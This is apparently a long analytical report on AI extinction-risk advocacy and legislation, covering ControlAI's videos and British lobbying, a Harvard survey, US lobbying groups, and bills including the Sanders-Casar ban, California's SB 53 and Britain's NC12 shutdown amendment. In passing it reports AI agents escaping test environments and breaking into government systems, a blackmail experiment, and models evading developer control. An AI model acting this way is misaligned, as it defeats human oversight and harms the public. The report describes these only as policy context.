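Groups want established creators because they draw far more views, as ControlAI's figures show. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow, which ControlAI sponsored, drew 1.8 million. ControlAI had made 14 videos with creators by January 2026, according to a post on the forum LessWrong by its founder, Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026).

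The gap between 8,000 and 1.8 million mostly reflects the size of the creators' existing audiences. Many of SciShow's regular viewers would also have watched an episode on another subject. Comparing the sponsored episode with the channel's other episodes from the same months would show whether the subject attracted or deterred viewers.

View counts are even less informative about persuasion, because they don't show how much of a video people watched, whether they believed it or whether they already agreed. Exposure to an argument can do little to persuade someone. Green made the sponsored episode and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel. He told the newspaper that he takes all these views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

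Chasing views can also change the message. Drew Spartz, whose blackmail video became popular after he retitled it, has since moved from news about the AI industry to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. He said such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". They may well attract more viewers, but viewers can't tell from a gripping story about one route to catastrophe how likely it is.

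Messages to politicians are better evidence because people have to decide to send them. By January 2026, according to Andrea, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages. That is about five each, so the number of senders is a better measure of how many people cared. The summary doesn't show how many of them came from the videos, which a group would want to know before paying for another one.

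### A film, a book and an evening at Harvard

The documentary *The AI Doc* brought the same warning to film audiences. Its trailer, which prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring of 2026. The film's own audience could have been much smaller.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached some people outside the field. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress four months after publication, and Green invited a co-author onto his channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that a blog in the name of the person accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home contained posts about the book. Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others in the industry blamed the "doomers" for incendiary rhetoric. A congressman and an alleged attacker are not typical readers, so these cases are weak evidence of how the book affects people in general.

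More systematic evidence exists about a live version of the book's argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, summarised it in a 13-minute talk at a public event at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, so Soares helped measure responses to his own talk. They published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

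About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them. Those 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% in the first survey to 60–80% in the second.

The median's 20-point jump overstates the change, because the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Most of the movement came from people who were fairly new to the subject.

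| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have gained more from the objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing could be easier to align. But the 20% figure for experts represents two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar material could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

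Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who choose to attend an evening talk about human extinction are unusual. Before the talk, 93% of this group agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A less sympathetic audience might have resisted the argument more, or been persuaded more because more of it was new to them.

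Forty of the 129 people who answered the first survey also have no matching answers to the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would exaggerate the talk's effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It could also be a reason for caution, because an hour is a short time to become confident about a question on which specialists disagree widely.

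### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI's best-documented work is its lobbying of the British Parliament, which lgonza and a co-author describe in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. In December 2024, ControlAI's staff started writing to parliamentarians without knowing any of them. They invited each one to a private briefing, online or in person, explained that superintelligence might cause human extinction, and then asked the politician to sign a statement.

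Signatories are meant to speak in public and then act in Parliament, for example through a debate, an amendment or a bill. One signatory used an article in PoliticsHome to promote "my bill" against superintelligence and mentioned having joined ControlAI's coalition. Each step requires a little more commitment than the one before, so a politician who would never have agreed to sponsor a bill in a first meeting may gradually come to do so.

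The statement is milder than the briefing. It cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A signatory can accept that they said this without sharing their fear. The statement's only direct warning is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories also praise specialised AI for helping science and public services, and ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

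ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't mention one. Leaving it out was probably good tactics, since a member of the governing party could sign while asking the government only to keep its word. But it means that the number of signatures doesn't measure how many politicians expect extinction or want a ban.

By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months by lgonza and the co-author's count, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's staff had held more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed.

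That rate is impressive for such a strange message from an unknown group, but it applies only to people who agreed to a meeting. lgonza and the co-author put the 125 signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. Even if every meeting was with a different politician, ControlAI had met only about one in nine of them. The others may have been too busy, but some had presumably read the invitation and weren't interested.

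The rate also can't account for all the signatures. If each of the 160 meetings had been with one uncommitted politician, they would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come from people who signed by email or had made up their minds before the meeting. Emails from voters explain few of them. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails, which led to five to ten signatures according to the assessment, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent.

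ControlAI could cheaply measure the effect of its briefings. It has far too few staff to brief every politician at once, so it could invite a randomly chosen half first and compare what the two halves did in Parliament over the next six months. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, even those who refused, because counting only those who accepted would bring back self-selection.

### How fast is 125?

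About three people worked on ControlAI's British parliamentary campaign for sixteen months, so it gained about 2.6 signatories for each of its roughly 48 staff-months. lgonza and the co-author compared its record with eight other British campaigns and judged it "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" they had found.

They disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Their figures are detailed enough for others to check the conclusion. Two of the eight campaigns aren't comparable, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The table uses the assessment's figures for the other six, and its last two columns are ratios of those figures.

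| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | Months | Parliamentary staff | Lawmakers per month | Per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | Signed a statement | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | Signed a statement | 93 | 16 | about 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
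| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net-zero policies | about 50 | 36 | 0.5–2 | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of MPs | 130 at its peak | 180 | 3–5 | 0.7 | 0.1–0.2 |
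| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | 375 | 480 | 6–8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The table supports the word "among" but no stronger claim. Zero Hour's supporters were all at Westminster, and it gained them at least as efficiently as ControlAI gained its supporters there. The People's Pledge signed up about seven MPs a month, while ControlAI signed up about three because only half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories sat in the Commons. The last two rows make ControlAI look better than it should, because organisations that have existed for decades spend much of their time keeping the members they have, and their totals stop growing once they have recruited most of the people who are interested.

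The campaigns also asked for different things. Zero Hour's supporters publicly backed specific legislation, while ControlAI's statement names no bill. lgonza and the co-author rate both demands as "high", but their example of a high demand is publicly backing specific legislation, so "moderate" would be a fairer rating for ControlAI's.

The assessment's best argument is that ControlAI had the hardest subject. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and before the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public wanted a referendum on the EU. When ControlAI sent its first emails, Ted Lieu, an American congressman, was the only serving legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Getting 93 members of the British Parliament to follow within a year and a half is an achievement.

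A new subject has some advantages, though. In 2024 the British parties had no settled positions on superintelligence for their MPs to defy, and no organised opponents were warning MPs against signing. Recruitment could become harder as the subject becomes more familiar. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number of supporters as "more than 125" in late July. At the earlier pace it would have been nearly 150 by then. ControlAI may not have updated a round number, or it may have moved its staff to other work.

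### The other side's meetings

In government transparency records from October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry. ControlAI, which was meeting backbenchers, had about one meeting with a minister. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the 530, or about five a week. Its ministers met Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind 37 times, compared with 28 meetings with everyone from outside the industry combined.

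These numbers don't show that the industry outlobbied ControlAI on extinction. Ministers have many reasons to meet Google, including investment, data centres and software for the health service, and the records don't show what anyone argued. Meetings with ministers also can't be compared with ControlAI's 160 briefings, because MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. lgonza and the co-author make the same point and add that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

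The records show a limit of ControlAI's strategy. Backbenchers can raise a subject, but in Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and almost always decides which bills pass. ControlAI's 125 supporters had little influence over either, whereas the people in those 530 meetings were talking directly to the government. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, however.

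### Two approaches in Washington

The Center for AI Policy, founded in June 2023, spent about two years lobbying the US Congress. According to a 2025 fundraising appeal by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, the group's staff met most of the congressional aides responsible for AI about once a quarter, for half an hour at a time. To find new contacts, they held happy hours and expert panels on subjects aides already cared about, such as AI and music. In February 2025, they brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI's dangers.

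The group asked for much more specific action than ControlAI did in Britain. It had written a model law, the Responsible AI Act, under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems and a new government office could block a release if the audit was inadequate. The group wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, but did not call for one.

The group, which averaged about six staff, held 406 congressional meetings. That is roughly three meetings per staff-month, close to ControlAI's rate in Britain, although the American figure includes every employee and the British one only the parliamentary team. Green-Lowe reports that three influential offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

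Outsiders can't check the three edits because Washington's conventions kept Green-Lowe from naming the offices. This makes the group's influence harder to demonstrate than that of ControlAI, which can publish a list of its supporters, even though an improved clause may matter more than a hundred signatures. Some of Green-Lowe's other claims are harder to accept. He credits the group with turning media coverage of AI safety from suspicion to "earnest support", which is a large change to attribute to six people and 46 press appearances.

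He also warned that the group had failed to raise enough money from its usual donors and would have to close within 30 days without more. He hoped the aides would ask for the group's advice if a frightening incident, or "warning shot", made Congress want a strong law. This is a reasonable case for lobbying that produces no immediate results, but it depends on the lobbyists, or at least their drafts, still being available when the incident comes. In November 2026, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) still cited the Responsible AI Act as one of the ambitious proposals available for such a moment.

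ControlAI began work in Washington in mid-2025 and reports that it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff", a phrase that leaves the split between the two unclear. lgonza and a co-author report that in roughly the first nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices. Meeting mainly with staff can be a deliberate choice, as it was for the Center for AI Policy, but a reader who skims ControlAI's phrase may think it briefed a hundred senators and representatives.

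The September 2026 warnings partly tested whether this groundwork mattered. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm in Congress to the warnings from Anthropic's staff. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that Jacob Coxon had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. This suggests that hundreds of briefings had not achieved much by themselves with those lawmakers. But a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was already under way when Coxon resigned, and Gold's sources considered it the only viable one before 2027. Earlier conversations may have helped to prepare it, though Gold's report doesn't connect it to any campaign group.

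### After the signature

ControlAI says its British campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords by January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it. On 8 September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

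ControlAI wrote the bill's text, but its influence on what politicians say is harder to judge. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. These are almost exactly ControlAI's aims. But the peer also recalled a lifelong interest in the subject and a first speech on it in their twenties, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). A briefing may have prompted the peer to speak and supplied some up-to-date arguments, but it can hardly have created their concern.

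The MP who opened a December 2025 debate on AI safety thanked two people from another campaign group, PauseAI, for help in preparing it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). If ControlAI and PauseAI both helped the same politician, each could reasonably list that politician, and adding up their reports would count the same success twice.

Fewer lawmakers have publicly asked for a ban than have signed the milder statement. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI published the letter three days after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. Even so, the letter had only about three-quarters as many signatories as the statement, which 93 Westminster lawmakers had signed by May. Some of those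 who signed only the statement may have been away or not been asked, but some probably want regulation without a ban.

Supporters of the campaign don't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who has led its call for formal recognition of the threat, told Ahmed that success would mean guardrails on superintelligence and also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Although she was not proposing that Britain build superintelligence, her answer shows how warning politicians about a powerful technology can also make them want more of it for their own country. The field feared something similar when it avoided public attention.

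The government has not adopted the campaign's main demand, and said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train the most advanced models there. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, since a developer who copies material without permission risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train a model.

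ControlAI may have had more influence on smaller measures. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was considering narrower action on risks to national security, and the campaign's statement also presents the danger as a national security risk. Burnham has also promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, where the 70 lawmakers want him to seek an international agreement. These similarities could reflect the campaign's influence, but ministers had plenty of other reasons to act, including attacks by AI agents on government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada by October.

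Parliament's interest was still growing in November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes the Plaid Cymru MP as saying "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can". The same day, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI. Its summary cites AI agents that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems to explain the loss of public trust. ControlAI had been telling politicians for almost two years that AI could escape human control, and by then news outlets were reporting on it too.

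## From governance proposal to bill and declaration

Alex Sobel's amendment and bill, both written with ControlAI's help, are part of a wider effort to turn campaigners' demands into law. Campaigners can leave the details vague, but anyone drafting a law has to specify who must obey it, what triggers it, how to recognise a dangerous system and who enforces the rule. They also need a reason that politicians can defend to voters. Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners and some company leaders pressed for a pause, a prohibition and compulsory testing. By the end of 2026, only compulsory testing had become law in the United States, in a reduced form and in individual states.

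### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It gave no test for deciding which systems were more powerful than GPT-4. Its reasons included propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". Over 30,000 people eventually signed, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), but no leading laboratory stopped.

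Three years later, on 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Under the official text (U.S. Senate, 2026), the bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The opening findings in a draft from Sanders's office quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), repeats the quotations.

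The bill would bind people who build data centres, whereas the letter was addressed to people who train models. That makes the bill easier to enforce, since data centres are hard to hide, and more appealing to voters who dislike data centres for other reasons. But the pause would be incomplete, because companies could keep training models in the data centres they already had. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

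The press release for the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also cited company leaders' conditional support for a pause or slowdown. According to the release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition.

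By November, Amodei was proposing a different approach in the second part of his essay on pacing. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and a rule for pacing the most advanced development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report on a post he wrote in December, adds that the speed limits would be waiting periods and that serious safety risks could delay or block a model's release.

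The trigger had moved from a named product to a process. This is an improvement, because "more powerful than GPT-4" would now cover models that nobody considers advanced. However, compliance would be harder to check. An inspector can find out whether a company has stopped training, but "too fast" is a matter of judgement that the company would have good reason to dispute.

The proposal pleased few people outside the company. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception". Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The timing was more favorable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that legislation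 had largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats would take control of both chambers in January.

### From the Statement on Superintelligence to a criminal ban

The Statement of October 2025 is a single sentence with a short preamble. Casar and Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
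|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Not specified | Any person or entity |
| What is forbidden | Developing superintelligence | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, or any system with one of six "precursor" traits |
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment |
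| How long it lasts | Until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Permanently, with a separate temporary pause on other advanced AI |
| Who enforces it | Nobody named | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years |
| Reason given | A range of dangers, from economic obsolescence to extinction | Humans could not control such machines |

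The definitions in the right-hand column come from Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The precursor traits come from Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), and the prison terms come from Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

The biggest change is in how capable an AI must be before the ban applies. The Statement's ban covers AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, while the Act's applies once an AI matches humans across "a broad range" of tasks. The summary doesn't specify whether those humans are experts or average people. Amodei, who does not support the Act, wrote in November that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". A prosecutor could reasonably argue that some systems on sale in 2026 already met the Act's threshold.

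The bill's sponsors and reporters described this definition in several ways. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which is a stricter test than matching it. Casar said on television that the ban covered AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off" (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*). His version is the easiest to support, but it describes a loss of control, whereas the first definition in the summary is about ability, and a very able system could still have an off switch.

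Reason, a libertarian magazine, focused its criticism on the precursor traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. A system with any one of the six traits would be illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do both. Reason concluded that the Act would outlaw systems already in use, and pointed out that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

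The sponsors had a good reason to include precursors, since a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late to prevent it. They also want to pause advanced AI, so they may intend the ban to cover today's leading models. But the pause ends when the new department has written its rules, while the ban on precursors has no end date. The word "possess" could also extend the ban to a business that had only downloaded a model.

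Casar partly answered the objection in a November interview, where he suggested a "skinny bill" that would only restrict recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. He thought some Republicans might support it. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the Act. Reason notes that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

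Sanders and Casar could have used a narrower definition of superintelligence from an earlier bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that bill in September 2025, three weeks before the Statement, to make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition as a system able to run without supervision for long stretches, "match or exceed" human thinking in "most domains", and perhaps rewrite itself to escape control. Sanders and Casar's summary also uses "match or exceed", which the Statement does not, so their definition probably draws more on the earlier bill. But they dropped the requirements about running unsupervised and escaping control, and replaced "most domains" with "a broad range".

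Gary Marcus, who has supported an AI agency since 2023, opposed the Act for another reason. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition would have addressed his objection to a permanent ban, but not his objection to one country acting alone.

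Marcus also reproduced two posts on X that show how quickly posts about a bill can drop its details. Sanders's own post mentioned only a pause. Another account posted that "All AI development in the United States will be paused", although the bill covers only advanced AI. When Marcus copied them, the inaccurate post had 309,000 views and Sanders's had 111,000.

### Testing and disclosure

California came closest to writing the safety groups' demands into law. In 2024 its legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53, which Newsom signed. France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The details of the Call below come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

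| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above the same computing threshold, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The six countries and ten companies that signed at launch |
| Main duties | Write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents |
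| How the danger is defined | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident with certain causes | No common limits |
| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Nobody |

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits and its duty to hold back a dangerous model. Developers it covers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, but they largely decide what the plan contains. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security". SB 53 kept the computing threshold, so the change that won his signature was mainly in what the law required of companies.

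Neither Californian text mentions extinction in its definition of the danger. Both define the danger by deaths and dollars of damage, which a court can count. SB 53 still covers loss of control, because it lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one of the causes of catastrophe.

The Paris Call has the weakest duties and the widest reach. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. By contrast, Amodei's November principles would bring back compulsory testing and audits. Federal lawmakers proposed both binding and voluntary measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that under the act, a government standards body would publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

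### A British emergency switch

Sobel's amendment, NC12, avoided the problem of defining superintelligence. On 18 March 2026, he and other MPs proposed adding it to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down during an "AI security or operational emergency". lgonza and a co-author explain that this meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

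This definition depends on the consequences, so a court would not have to decide how intelligent the system was. A fault in ordinary software used to run a power grid might qualify. Superintelligence is covered only in a report that the minister would have to write on possible causes of such emergencies. The drawback is that the power applies late. Shutting down British data centres would do little about a model with copies running in other countries.

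The amendment's eleven co-sponsors came from three parties and included John McDonnell, on the left of Labour, and Desmond Swayne, on the right of the Conservatives. The Commons had not considered it by May. In November a Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI among the gaps in British law.

### Drafting help and other signs of influence

In a few cases, campaigners' or companies' influence on a policy text has been acknowledged, as with ControlAI's input to NC12. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and SB 1047's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Companies also shaped the bill. After Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, Wiener accepted several and said he believed they addressed the company's core concerns. One change limited the state's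 power to sue before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic's role in federal legislation became public in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that the company's staff had drafted its ideas as legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it. Amodei said that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the document. According to 凤凰网, he also conceded that its section on overriding state laws was too broad. Including such a broad section was a serious mistake for a company that says federal rules should be a minimum, because it could override stronger state laws.

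A request from a congressional office is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between an essay and a bill, though none of this shows that Congress will adopt Anthropic's text.

The link between the 2025 Statement and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is less direct. Sanders knew the Statement, because he had quoted it in his March bill. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement of the Act also cited a more recent cause, the break-in at Hugging Face. Perhaps the Statement made a prohibition thinkable and the break-in made it urgent, but the public documents don't show how much either mattered. Jacob Coxon's warning can't have prompted the Act, because Sanders and Casar announced it five days before he resigned from Anthropic.

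The Lobby's *S.Res. 490* (2025) records that on 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the Statement appeared, a senator introduced a resolution affirming the importance of American "artificial intelligence dominance". The resolution could have been a reply to the Statement, but it could equally have been another expression of a view that many senators already held, so the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

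### Different reasons for different audiences

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned the subject to employment, saying "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and calling that his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had still not said what his worst fear was, and Altman then spoke of causing "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

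Sanders and Casar have given several reasons for the bill. When Sanders introduced it, he said scientists had been clear that AI was "an existential threat to humanity". The written summary, which other congressional offices would read, adds that a system able to disempower humanity might do so by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". In an interview with the progressive outlet MeidasTouch, reported by Common Dreams, Casar talked about companies that were "trying to get rid of a huge number of people's jobs". These reasons are compatible, and what politicians talk about depends partly on what interviewers ask. But the bill would do little for people worried mainly about unemployment, since AI well short of superintelligence can replace workers.

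Coalitions often form around protecting children. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked a law like SB 53. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who helped defeat it, argued that states had to be free to protect their citizens until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act. AI safety groups had also opposed the measure, and they got the result they wanted through an argument mostly about other dangers. That victory would help them little if Congress passed a children's law and then tried to override the states again.

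Warnings to legislators usually present AI risk as a national security issue because governments already have ministries, budgets and emergency powers for national security. NC12 and ControlAI's statement both do this without mentioning another country. In Washington, such warnings usually also mention China, as Jack Clark of Anthropic did when he told a House committee about the blackmail experiment.

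### Does the China argument speed up the race?

Critics say that people who warn about AI defeat their own purpose when they bring up China, because a politician who fears losing a race will want to go faster. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) made this criticism of Amodei's September essay. Bauschard agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he saw a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control while insisting that America must stay ahead. He asked why anyone should assume that the leading country would still control such a powerful system.

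Others thought the same essay was too soft on China. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had made a similar criticism of the 2025 Statement, pointing out that shortly after the Statement appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

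Roussel and colleagues used game theory to work out when a state would gain by pausing. In their model, winning the race without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing it without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe in which everyone loses C, and pausing carries no such risk.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which gives it an expected value of 1 − W/2. If one secretly races and is sure to win unless disaster strikes, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C. When the winner takes everything (W = 1), cheating is the better choice as long as C is below about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe would be less than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. When W is 0.7, cheating is better only if C is below about 1.3. The more a state expects to lose by coming second, the worse it must think a catastrophe would be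 before it will keep to a pause.

Someone who tells lawmakers that losing control of AI would be a disaster is trying to raise their estimate of C. Adding that China must not get there first raises their estimate of W, which has the opposite effect, so the critics' claim makes sense in theory.

The model also provides the best defence of the China argument. Racing is most tempting when two rivals are almost level, and a country with a long lead can slow down with less risk of losing it. Amodei takes roughly this position. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which are meant to keep China behind. But in some versions of the model, the country that is behind races because its rival has paused.

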